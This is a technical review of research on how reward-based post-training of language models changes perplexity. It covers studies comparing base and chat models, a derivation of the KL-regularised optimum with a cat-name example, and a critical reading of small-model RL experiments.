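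Most of these effects cancel when researchers compare a model before and after training with the same tokeniser and settings, but the effect of formatting remains because only the later version has learned the chat format.

### Predicting vs. Acting

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured both reference-text perplexity and self-perplexity for base models, which had only been pretrained, and for preference-trained versions of them. They compared Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and OLMo with OLMo RLHF.

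They used nine text collections. Three were typical pretraining sources: Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers from arXiv. Two contained BBC news stories and arXiv papers published after the models were developed, so the models couldn't have memorised them. One consisted of instructions with answers, and three of conversations with chat assistants. The preference-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine. The increase on conversations is more surprising than the increase on scientific papers, because these models were trained to chat.

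To test whether the preference-trained models retained a hidden ability to predict text, Li and colleagues continued training both the base models and the preference-trained models on text from each collection. The preference-trained models still predicted text less well, even for instructions and conversations. The researchers conclude only that the lost ability is not trivial to recover.

Perplexity can also rise because a model has become overconfident, even if it still ranks the possible next words correctly. Li and colleagues tested whether the ranking changes by using the Shannon Game, which ignores the probabilities and counts how many wrong words the model ranks above the right one. On the final words of stories from the LAMBADA dataset, the average count rose from 7.62 for the Llama 2 base model with 7 billion parameters to 9.99 for its chat version, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the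 models with 70 billion parameters. The share of exactly right guesses fell from 68% to 57% for the smaller model, but only from 68% to 66% for the larger one. The larger chat model still guessed the right word first almost as often as its base model, but it ranked the alternatives less well.

The result was reversed on the models' own text. Li and colleagues had each model continue openings from 11 datasets and then score its own continuations, and the preference-trained models had lower self-perplexity. On their own text, they gave the most probable token an average probability of almost 0.9, while base models gave it well under 0.7 on both human text and their own. But on human text, the preference-trained models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

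The preference-trained models' answers were also less varied, which could by itself explain their lower self-perplexity. Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases. The base model was still less confident, even on text it had produced by always choosing its most probable token.

They also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. For preference-trained models, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt on average. The researchers call such recurring passages "anchor spans" and think they work as an outline that keeps a long answer on course. They argue that writing towards a goal requires a model to keep its own next sentences predictable, that modelling other people's text requires it to preserve how unpredictable people are, and that a model with fixed capacity can't be the best at both. The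 two changes occurred together in these models, but the experiments don't show that they have to. The researchers tested few model families and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds.

### Later measurements

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) repeats the comparison on dialogue. A model that has learned how people talk should have about the same perplexity on human replies as on its own sampled replies. This was nearly true of the base models, but the instruction-tuned models had very low perplexity on their own replies and much higher perplexity on the human ones.

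In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measured reference-text perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Perplexity rose by just over 4, from 9.856 for Llama 2 7B to 13.911 for its chat version. It rose by almost 3, from 9.803 for OLMo 2 7B to 12.762 for the version trained with direct preference optimisation. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered each base model's perplexity by about 1, so post-training (all the training after pretraining) raised perplexity more than the extra parameters lowered it.

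Their study mainly aimed to find where the models differed. For each word, they combined a numerical description of its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it. They then trained a small network to sort the words into thousands of overlapping groups and kept the groups in which one model clearly did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described what each group's words had in common, and the researchers corrected some of its labels. The chat models did better on some groups related to dialogue and conversation. This is compatible with Li's result on chat data, because a model can predict certain words in conversations better and still have higher perplexity on the conversations overall.

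Yuan and colleagues approached the question through compression. A program can use a language model's probabilities to compress text, and a token with probability $p$ then takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits. The average compressed size per token is therefore the base-2 logarithm of perplexity. They define a model's information capacity as

$$\text{information capacity} = \frac{\text{raw bits per token} - \text{compressed bits per token} + b}{\log_2(\text{operations per token})}$$

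where $b$ is a constant for each dataset, set so that small and large models of one family get similar values. This is a measure of efficiency, and it can't be read as a perplexity. Across model families it mostly tracks the tokeniser: its correlation with raw bits per token was above 0.98. But a model and its chat version normally share a tokeniser and use the same amount of computation, so a change between them comes from prediction.

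Yuan and colleagues compared models on 200,000 mixed texts and found that post-training lowered information capacity. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, it fell from 0.17628 to 0.15995. Solving the formula for perplexity gives an increase from about 6.1 to 9.2, or 50%. They attribute the drop to newer post-training methods that use more reinforcement learning, since models such as Qwen3 lost more. They also report that a second Seed-OSS base model, trained without synthetic instruction data, had almost the same information capacity, 0.17633, so instructions in the pretraining data had little effect on it. However, comparing base and post-trained models doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before it.

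*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, has almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for English words and another for non-words. The model reads the transcript and predicts each key press. Only the responses are scored, so this is a much narrower measurement than perplexity on whole documents.

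Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families predicted people's responses worse than their base models in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that had also learned to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they are growing. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the effect rose from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people's responses.

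Overconfidence alone can't explain this result either. On the experiments with a fixed set of options, the models' most probable answer matched the participants' choice less often after post-training. It would have matched just as often if post-training had only made the models more confident in the same predictions. Adding the chat template made the predictions worse, most of all for Qwen3, so the missing template that seems to have hurt Gemma on MMLU doesn't explain the gap here.

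Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments. It predicted people better than its base model did on new tasks (d = 0.28). So further training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people if the model is trained to predict them. This result doesn't show whether one model can both predict people well and be a good assistant, since Centaur wasn't trained to be an assistant.

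### How much is due to preference training?

Li, Tjuatja, Yuan, Binz and their colleagues all compare post-trained models with base models. Between the two, developers usually fine-tune on example answers before they start preference training. The starting model for preference training is therefore not the base model, and these studies can't determine how much of the rise in perplexity happened in the preference stage. Several smaller experiments measured perplexity immediately before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, and most found little change:

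| Model and training | Test text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, direct preference optimisation | WikiText-2 | 29.70 | 29.86 |
| GPT-2, direct preference optimisation | WikiText-2 | 21.7 | 23.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, reinforcement learning | WikiText-2 | 6.939 | 6.966 |
| CodeLlama-7B, reinforcement learning | Wikipedia articles | 5.9850 | 5.9874 |

The two GPT-2 results come from *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Both trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, and toxicity fell from 48% to 36% in the first and from 0.453 to 0.208 in the second. But their training setups made a small change in perplexity likely. Both built their preference pairs from sentences in WikiText-2, which also supplied the test text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*,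 GPT-2's parameters hardly changed, and the preferred continuations were the ones GPT-2 itself wrote when it always chose its most probable token, so the training rewarded it for much of what it already did.

The Llama 2 result comes from the film-review experiment. The model had already been through chat training, so its starting perplexity of 6.939 included any damage from that stage. The reward was for classifying reviews correctly and wasn't based on people's preferences. Supervised fine-tuning on the same task raised perplexity more, to 7.384, which is some evidence that it can do more harm than reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) also found almost no change in CodeLlama's perplexity on code and scientific papers, but that study trained the model to act as an agent, again without preference pairs.

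Better counter-examples come from models that went through full post-training. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on professional writing, including stories from the *New Yorker*. It measures the gap between a model's perplexity on the human continuation of a text and on its own continuation. Across 22 combinations of model family and text collection, instruction tuning significantly widened the gap in 18 to 20, depending on the measure, and significantly lowered self-perplexity in 18. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, which hardly changed. Both are ordinary, widely used instruction-tuned models, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't have to cause a large loss of predictive ability, at least for this kind of text.

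## Why does training for reward change perplexity?

Models usually predict human text less well after post-training, though the decline ranges from large to almost none. The training objective partly explains this. Its best solution is known, so one can calculate how each kind of perplexity would change at that solution.

### The best possible aligned model

Take a single prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability after training. The objective is the average reward score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

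$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The best possible aligned model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The proof is short. Taking logs of the formula and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

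Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective makes $p(y)$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, so training can only raise the objective by bringing $q$ closer to $q^*$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $q^*$ is the only optimum. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a shorter version of the proof.

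The rearranged equation expresses reward as a scaled log-ratio of two probabilities plus a constant. The scaled log-ratio is the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation, and the constant, $\beta \ln Z$, is the arbitrary zero point of the reward for a given prompt.

Training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between their reward scores. The two bread answers differed by 1.5 points, so the odds in favour of the freezer answer would grow 20-fold with β at 0.5 and 3.3 million-fold with β at 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default. About 82% of raters would prefer the freezer answer at this gap, but with β at 0.1 the trained model is almost certain to give it over the other, unless the starting model gave it a tiny probability.

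Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior belief, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. They argue that this would be a defect even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should be able to produce more than one text. They also note that researchers had seen outputs become less fluent and less varied when training for reward on tasks including translation, summarisation, story-writing and dialogue.

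### Three cat names

To see the effect on perplexity, suppose a model answers the prompt "Suggest a name for my cat" with Luna 60% of the time, Biscuit 30% and Ptolemy 10%. The reward model gives higher scores to more unusual names, so Luna scores 0, Biscuit 1 and Ptolemy 2. β is 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Product | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
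| Luna | 0.6 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.2785 |
| Biscuit | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.3785 |
| Ptolemy | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.3430 |

The products add up to $Z$ = 2.154, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the last column. The average reward rises from 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50 to 0.3785 × 1 + 0.3430 × 2 = 1.06. The KL divergence is 0.30, so the objective is 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the original model. Always answering Ptolemy would get the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 2.30 would reduce the objective to −0.30.

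Perplexity here treats each name as one unit, as if it were a single token. If people choose names in the same proportions as the starting model, the reference-text perplexity before training is

$$\exp(0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303) = \exp(0.898) = 2.45$$

where 0.511, 1.204 and 2.303 are the negative logs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After training, the text is the same but the model's probabilities have changed:

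$$\exp(0.6 \times 1.278 + 0.3 \times 0.971 + 0.1 \times 1.070) = \exp(1.165) = 3.21$$

For output perplexity the text changes and the scorer stays fixed. With the starting model as the scorer, the aligned model's answers have a perplexity of

$$\exp(0.2785 \times 0.511 + 0.3785 \times 1.204 + 0.3430 \times 2.303) = \exp(1.388) = 4.01$$

With the rewards reversed, Luna scores 2, Biscuit 1 and Ptolemy 0. The products are 4.433, 0.815 and 0.100, and the new probabilities are 0.829, 0.152 and 0.019.

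| | Unusual names score higher | Common names score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 → 1.06 | 1.50 → 1.81 |
| Reference-text perplexity | 2.45 → 3.21 | 2.45 → 2.93 |
| Output perplexity (scorer: starting model) | 2.45 → 4.01 | 2.45 → 1.92 |
| Self-perplexity | 2.45 → 2.98 | 2.45 → 1.68 |

The average reward and the reference-text perplexity rise in both cases. The other two perplexities rise in one case and fall in the other.

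The strength of the penalty matters as much as the rewards. If β were 0.1 in the first case, the aligned model would answer Ptolemy more than 99.9% of the time. Its self-perplexity would be almost exactly 1. Its output perplexity would be almost exactly 10, because the starting model gave Ptolemy a probability of one in ten. Its reference-text perplexity would be about 800,000, because it would give almost no probability to the names people usually choose.

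### Reference-text perplexity

The rise in reference-text perplexity isn't specific to the cat names. Whenever reference texts follow the starting model's distribution, any change to the model raises their perplexity. The log of the perplexity goes up by exactly

$$\sum_y p(y) \ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \text{KL}(\text{starting model} \,\|\, \text{aligned model})$$

which is positive unless the two models are the same. This holds for any aligned model, whether or not it has reached the optimum and whether or not its answers are better. A model that already matches a source of text can only get worse at predicting it.

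The divergence in this formula runs in the opposite direction from the one developers penalise, so a small KL penalty does not guarantee a small rise in reference-text perplexity. If the aligned model stopped giving an answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, and kept the others in proportion, the penalised divergence would be only 0.01. But the reference-text perplexity would be infinite, because some reference texts would now have a probability of zero.

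Perplexity averages over tokens, so its rise can still look modest for long answers. A divergence of 20 spread over answers of 200 tokens adds 0.1 to the log of the perplexity, which raises the perplexity by about 10%.

When training moves the model only slightly, both divergences are close to the variance of the reward scores divided by $2\beta^2$, and the gain in average reward is close to the variance divided by β. Doubling the reward gain therefore roughly quadruples the rise in the log of reference-text perplexity. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which average reward also grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, which they could not explain within their Bayesian account at the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a square-root upper bound in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If rewards are normally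 distributed with standard deviation σ, a model that has moved by a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Real reference texts needn't follow the starting model's distribution. They may have come from careful writers whose answers resemble the ones raters prefer, and then training can lower their perplexity. The optimum gives the exact condition. Write $h$ for the distribution of the reference texts. The log of their perplexity changes by

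$$\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y h(y)\, r(y)$$

so perplexity falls if the reference texts' average reward is above $\beta \ln Z$. That threshold always lies between the average reward of the starting model's answers and that of the aligned model's answers. In the first cat example it is 0.77, between 0.50 and 1.06.

For instance, if a panel of cat experts chose Ptolemy 60% of the time, Biscuit 30% and Luna 10%, their choices would have an average reward of 1.5. Training would reduce the perplexity of their choices from 6.01 to 2.89. The same training raised the perplexity of ordinary people's choices from 2.45 to 3.21. So a single training run could raise perplexity on Wikipedia and lower it on expert answers to users' questions. But Li and colleagues found that perplexity rose even on conversations with chat assistants. Either those conversations scored too low to pass the threshold, or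 the models they tested had moved away from the formula's optimum.

### Output perplexity

Training for reward raises output perplexity if high-reward answers tend to be improbable under the scorer, the model used to measure perplexity, and lowers it if they tend to be probable. This follows from a rule in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) for a distribution reweighted by a score. As the weight on the score increases, the average of any other quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. Here the weight is 1/β, the score is the reward, and the other quantity is an answer's negative log-probability under the scorer. The scorer can be the starting model or an unrelated one such as GPT-2, and two scorers can give opposite results for the same training run.

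Weakening the penalty can also change whether perplexity rises or falls. If Luna scored 1.9, Biscuit 0 and Ptolemy 2, training with β at 1 would mostly replace Biscuit with Luna, and output perplexity would fall from 2.45 to 2.26. With β at 0.05, Ptolemy's small advantage over Luna would matter most, and output perplexity would rise to 4.48.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without any training. With the original scores of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-2 returns Luna 36% of the time, Biscuit 45% and Ptolemy 19%. The average reward is 0.83 and the output perplexity is 3.20. But the language model's parameters haven't changed, so its perplexity on reference text is still 2.45. Comparing best-of-N with a trained model on reference-text perplexity therefore only compares the original model with the trained one.

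Developers who want predictable answers could add the starting model's log-probability to the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to lowering the starting model's temperature and then training as usual. With the log-probability added at full weight, the optimum squares each starting probability before multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the first cat example, adding this term would lower output perplexity from 4.01 to 2.60, but it would also lower the average reward from 1.06 to 0.58, because it penalizes the name the reward model scores highest for being rare.

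Both perplexities can change at once in real models. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. During training, the base models' perplexity on the trained models' answers fell, and the trained models' perplexity on the base models' answers rose. The same thing happened in the second cat example, where common names scored higher.

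### When training misses the optimum

With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so rare correct answers stay as probable relative to common ones as they were before. Nguyen and colleagues argue that actual training differs from the formula because the algorithm learns only from answers the model happens to sample. It reinforces solutions that were already probable and seldom encounters rare ones. On problems where correct solutions are improbable, it can even reinforce a confident wrong answer. The trained models were right more often on a single try, but after about 300 training steps, despite the KL penalty, they solved fewer problems than the base model when each had 256 tries.

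This result illustrates two ways training can go wrong, which Korbak and colleagues distinguish. The target can be bad because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or training can fail to reach the target. The target may be impossible to reach, since it is a distribution over every possible answer and there may be no setting of the model's parameters that reproduces it. The same network also answers all the prompts, so training on some prompts changes its predictions on others, and on Wikipedia text that no reward model scored. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover these side effects.

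Researchers can approximate the optimum without training a language model. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from one fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and weighted each answer by its exponentiated reward score. This gives the optimum for that pool of answers at any β, with no training error. The reward model's mistakes still affect the result, and they matter more as the divergence grows.

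### A trade-off within one model

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use the same optimum to reach a conclusion about sets of answers from a single aligned model. In logs, the formula is

$$\ln q^*(y) = \ln p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

They sample $N$ answers from the aligned model and average both sides. For a large set, the average of the left side is almost certain to be close to its expected value, which is $-H$, where $H$ is the aligned model's entropy. The average log-probability under the starting model and the average reward divided by β must then add up to nearly a constant. Their proposition is

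$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(y_i) + H - \ln Z\right| < \varepsilon\right) > 1 - \delta$$

For any fixed margin ε, the chance of an exception, δ, shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. In the first cat example, the average log-probability is −1.388 and the average reward is 1.064, which add up to −0.323. The constant, $\ln Z - H$, is 0.768 − 1.091, which is also −0.323. If two sets of answers have exactly the same sum, the set with the higher average reward must have the lower average log-probability.

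The proof assumes that the aligned model has finite entropy and that the log-probabilities of its answers have finite variance. Neither is true of every possible language model. For example, Tan and colleagues construct one that writes only strings of the letter "a" and has infinite entropy. But they prove that both hold for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, because a transformer always has some minimum probability of ending its answer at the next token. For such models, the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially with $N$. The aligned model also doesn't have to be the optimum for the reward model used in training, because the proposition still holds when the model's implicit reward replaces the reward score.

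The result applies only to answers sampled from one finished model. It doesn't predict what happens during training, because each new aligned model has its own $H$ and $Z$, and therefore its own constant. When common names scored higher, training raised the average reward from 1.50 to 1.81 and made the answers more probable under the starting model.

Even for one model, the proposition constrains only the sum of the two averages. If that model gave 100 answers, a typical set would be 83 Luna, 15 Biscuit and 2 Ptolemy, with an average reward of 1.81 and an average log-probability of −0.65. Another ordinary set would be 88, 11 and 1, where both averages are higher, at 1.87 and −0.60. When answers are independent draws from one model, the correlation between the two averages across random sets of equal size equals the correlation between reward and log-probability across single answers. As the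 sets grow, the pair of averages converges to a single point. Researchers see a downward line only if they spread the sets out, by picking unusual ones or by sampling in different ways.

Tan and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment on 1,000 artificial strings, choosing probabilities so that strings with higher reward also tended to be more probable under the starting model (a rank correlation of 0.43). They then built 1,000 sets of 100,000 samples each to span ten bands of average log-probability. Among the sets that were typical of the aligned model, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.92. The typical sets were more probable than the others by a factor of about 10⁸⁴ at the median.

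The experiment on real models used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful, along with its starting model and its reward model. Two answers to each of 1,000 prompts were sampled with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across individual answers, log-probability and reward had a rank correlation of 0.38. Across sets of answers, the correlation between the averages for each set was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave answers that were less probable under the starting model and had higher average reward, so a developer could use the temperature to choose a balance between probability and reward.

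Tan and colleagues describe the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship at one level of the data disappears or reverses at another. They take the idea from Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024). *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* found that among translations of the same sentence, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent. For example, of three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book", the one human raters marked as most accurate was the least natural. Across whole collections of sentences, however, accuracy and fluency as estimated by a translation model rose together, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.69. The levels are swapped in Tan's data, where the positive relationship is among single answers and the trade-off is between averages.

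The correlation of −0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks. Tan and colleagues calculated it from 50,000 sets of answers, which they made by repeatedly resampling 25 batches of 2,000 answers, one batch for each sampling setting. Sets resampled from the same batch are nearly identical, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between the 25 settings.

Their log-probabilities are also summed over whole answers, not averaged per token. A long answer has a lower total than a short one even if every word is predictable, a problem Lim and colleagues point out in their own fluency measure. If some sampling settings produced longer answers and the reward model favoured them, the same downward line could appear without any change in perplexity.

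Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained by direct preference optimisation and found a correlation of −0.97. For this model, they calculated the reward from the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the starting model's probability, so the reward goes down whenever the starting model's probability goes up and the aligned model's stays the same. This makes a strong negative correlation much easier to get than with a separately trained reward model. The −0.97 therefore adds little to the evidence from Llama 2.

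## Can the reward score rise while perplexity and reference overlap stay flat or worsen?

The reward score can rise while perplexity and reference overlap stay flat or worsen, as a set of small training runs shows, though in more than half of those runs the reward score didn't rise. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five language models by reinforcement learning and measured reward score, perplexity and ROUGE before and after.

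### The fifteen runs

Haque and colleagues trained five models, three from the Pythia family and two from the SmolLM2 family. The models had between 70 and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each was trained separately on three text collections, for fifteen runs in total: TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles).

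In each run, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 texts from the collection to get a starting model. They then trained a copy of it as a reward model on preference pairs. Finally, they trained the starting model to raise its score from the reward model, with a KL penalty, for 250 steps of 32 answers each.

No person labelled the preference pairs. The chosen answer was always the original continuation of a text, and the rejected answer was a damaged version of it or a continuation from a different text. An invented example, for a story that begins with a dog losing its ball:

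| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Chosen | "He looked under the bed. The ball was there. He wagged his tail." |
| Rejected (cut short) | "He looked under the bed. The" |
| Rejected (sentences shuffled) | "He wagged his tail. The ball was there. He looked under the bed." |
| Rejected (from another text) | "The king put on his crown and went outside." |

All the rejected answers consist of sentences from the original collection, so the training pairs never contrasted a clear sentence with a clumsy one, or a lively story with a repetitive one. A higher reward score in this study therefore mainly indicates that an answer looks less like a truncated, scrambled or off-topic text. Haque and colleagues list the synthetic pairs as a limitation and suggest that human labels could give a stronger signal.

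They tested every model on 200 prompts it hadn't seen in training. They scored the answers with the same reward model they had used in training.

### What happened to the three numbers

These five runs show the range of results. The last column is the number of distinct words in the answers divided by the total number of words, so a low value means repetitive text. Reward scores aren't comparable between rows because Haque and colleagues report each run on its own scale.

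| Run | Reward score | Perplexity | ROUGE-1 | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, TinyStories | −4.28 → −2.92 | 6.5 → 7.3 | 0.351 → 0.323 | 0.119 → 0.110 |
| SmolLM2-360M, TinyStories | 1.69 → 2.41 | 5.3 → 5.3 | 0.355 → 0.335 | 0.135 → 0.156 |
| SmolLM2-360M, Wikitext | 2.71 → 2.98 | 16.7 → 16.9 | 0.206 → 0.141 | 0.227 → 0.310 |
| Pythia-410M, CNN/DailyMail | 1.20 → 0.94 | 16.2 → 17.1 | 0.263 → 0.274 | 0.225 → 0.213 |
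| Pythia-410M, Wikitext | 1.14 → 0.10 | 25.4 → 27.5 | 0.219 → 0.216 | 0.165 → 0.144 |

Only the runs in the top three rows had a statistically significant gain in reward. In all three, perplexity stayed flat or got worse and ROUGE-1 fell. The fall in ROUGE-1 is a little surprising because the reward models had learned to prefer original continuations, and ROUGE measures overlap with the same kind of text.

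The SmolLM2-360M run on Wikitext lost almost a third of its reference overlap while its vocabulary became much more varied. Haque and colleagues link the two changes, since a model that uses more varied words will match fewer of the reference's. Shorter answers could also explain both changes. The share of distinct words tends to be higher in short texts, and a short answer has fewer chances to match the reference. A reward model that has learned to reject cut-off text might well give higher scores to answers that end cleanly before the length limit. The published tables don't include answer lengths, so readers can't check whether the answers got shorter.

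Pythia-410M had the largest reward gain on TinyStories, but its answers became more repetitive. The share of distinct words fell slightly, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.456 to 0.390. Haque and colleagues illustrate this run with one story in which the starting model gets stuck on a conversation about laundry and the aligned model keeps to the topic. Given the averages, this example probably isn't typical.

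Across all fifteen runs, the reward score rose in seven and fell in eight, although one of the falls was only 0.001. Perplexity and ROUGE-1 changed in much the same way in both groups:

| | Runs | Perplexity rose | ROUGE-1 fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score rose | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Reward score fell | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Higher perplexity makes sense if the reference texts follow the starting model's distribution, since any change to the model then raises their perplexity. In these runs, you couldn't tell from the changes in perplexity and ROUGE-1 which models had gained reward.

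A flat result can also mean that training didn't happen. When Haque and colleagues used a common software setup without their fixes, it silently froze the parameters they were trying to train. The model went through the training loop, but its reward score didn't change.

### Which perplexity did they measure?

When describing their method, Haque and colleagues say they computed perplexity on the text that the models generated. In a later comparison with other models, however, they label the same figures as perplexity on reference text.

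The perplexity figures probably come from reference text rather than generated text. Pythia-70M had a perplexity of 115 on Wikitext before reinforcement learning, and only 19% of the word pairs in its answers were distinct. Text that repetitive should be easy to predict, so its perplexity should be lower. Haque and colleagues also don't name a separate model that could have scored the generated text. If the figures came from generated text, the rise from 6.5 to 7.3 would mean that Pythia-410M's stories became less predictable, which could be good or bad.

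The later comparison is between the SmolLM2 models and instruction-tuned versions released by their developers. SmolLM2-360M-Instruct was worse than Haque's aligned model at predicting news articles, with a perplexity of 14.7 against 12.8, but it had a higher reward score, 3.08 against 2.36. So reward and perplexity can also rank two finished models differently. Haque and colleagues conclude that their system outperformed instruction-tuned models, but their aligned models had a higher reward than the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 of the same size in only three of six comparisons.

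Those comparisons require scores on the same scale. Haque and colleagues say they used the same reward model for every language model on a given collection, but their own models' scores are identical to scores they elsewhere describe as specific to each run. The two descriptions can't both be right. If the reward models did differ, the comparisons with instruction-tuned models are meaningless, because each reward model's scores have their own zero point.

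### Why a large gain wins so few comparisons

Pythia-410M's average reward on TinyStories rose by 1.355 points, and Haque and colleagues report a win rate of 59.9% for the aligned model over the starting model. They didn't count wins. They assumed that each model's scores follow a normal distribution and calculated how often a random score from the aligned model would exceed a random score from the starting model:

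$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{average gain}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{after}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{before}}^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.355}{\sqrt{3.48^2 + 4.14^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.25) \approx 0.599$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores over the 200 prompts, and Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

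The average gain is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the difference between two random scores (5.41), so the starting model's answer still scores higher about 40% of the time. SmolLM2-360M gained about half as much on the same collection (0.724), but its scores varied less, and its win rate was almost the same at 59.7%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1.355 on every prompt would mean that about 79% of raters preferred the aligned model's answer. But the gaps in this run had a standard deviation of 5.41, and averaging the Bradley–Terry prediction over gaps with that mean and spread gives about 59%. An average reward gain can't be converted into a share of raters who prefer the aligned model without knowing how much the gaps vary.

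The formula also treats the two scores as independent, as if the models had answered different prompts, so each prompt's constant doesn't cancel. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard deviation of the difference would be 3.85 and the win rate would be 64%. Comparing the two answers to each prompt directly would have avoided this problem.

Whatever the exact figure, it comes from the reward model's scores for a language model trained to raise those same scores, and no person judged any of these comparisons.

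The significance tests also don't show whether a second training run would give the same gain, because Haque and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from the spread of scores over prompts, not by repeating the training. They also tested fifteen runs, and at the usual 5% level about one in twenty tests will look significant by chance when there is no real effect. The gains on TinyStories and Pythia-410M's loss on Wikitext remain significant after a correction for this, but SmolLM2-360M's gain on Wikitext, with a p-value of about 0.02, does not.

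### Does the starting model have to be fluent?

Haque and colleagues explain the mixed results with their capacity-headroom hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning helps small models only when the starting model is fluent (perplexity under about 20) and the reward score distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A weak model's answers are so unlike those the reward model saw in training that their scores are mostly noise.

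The results fit this reading up to a point. All the gains above 0.2 came from starting models with a perplexity under 20, and the two gains above that threshold were tiny, at 0.044 and 0.015. But grouping the runs by text collection separates gains from losses at least as well:

| Group | Runs | Reward rose | Reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting perplexity under 20 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Starting perplexity over 20 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
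| TinyStories | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Wikitext | 5 | 3 | 2 |
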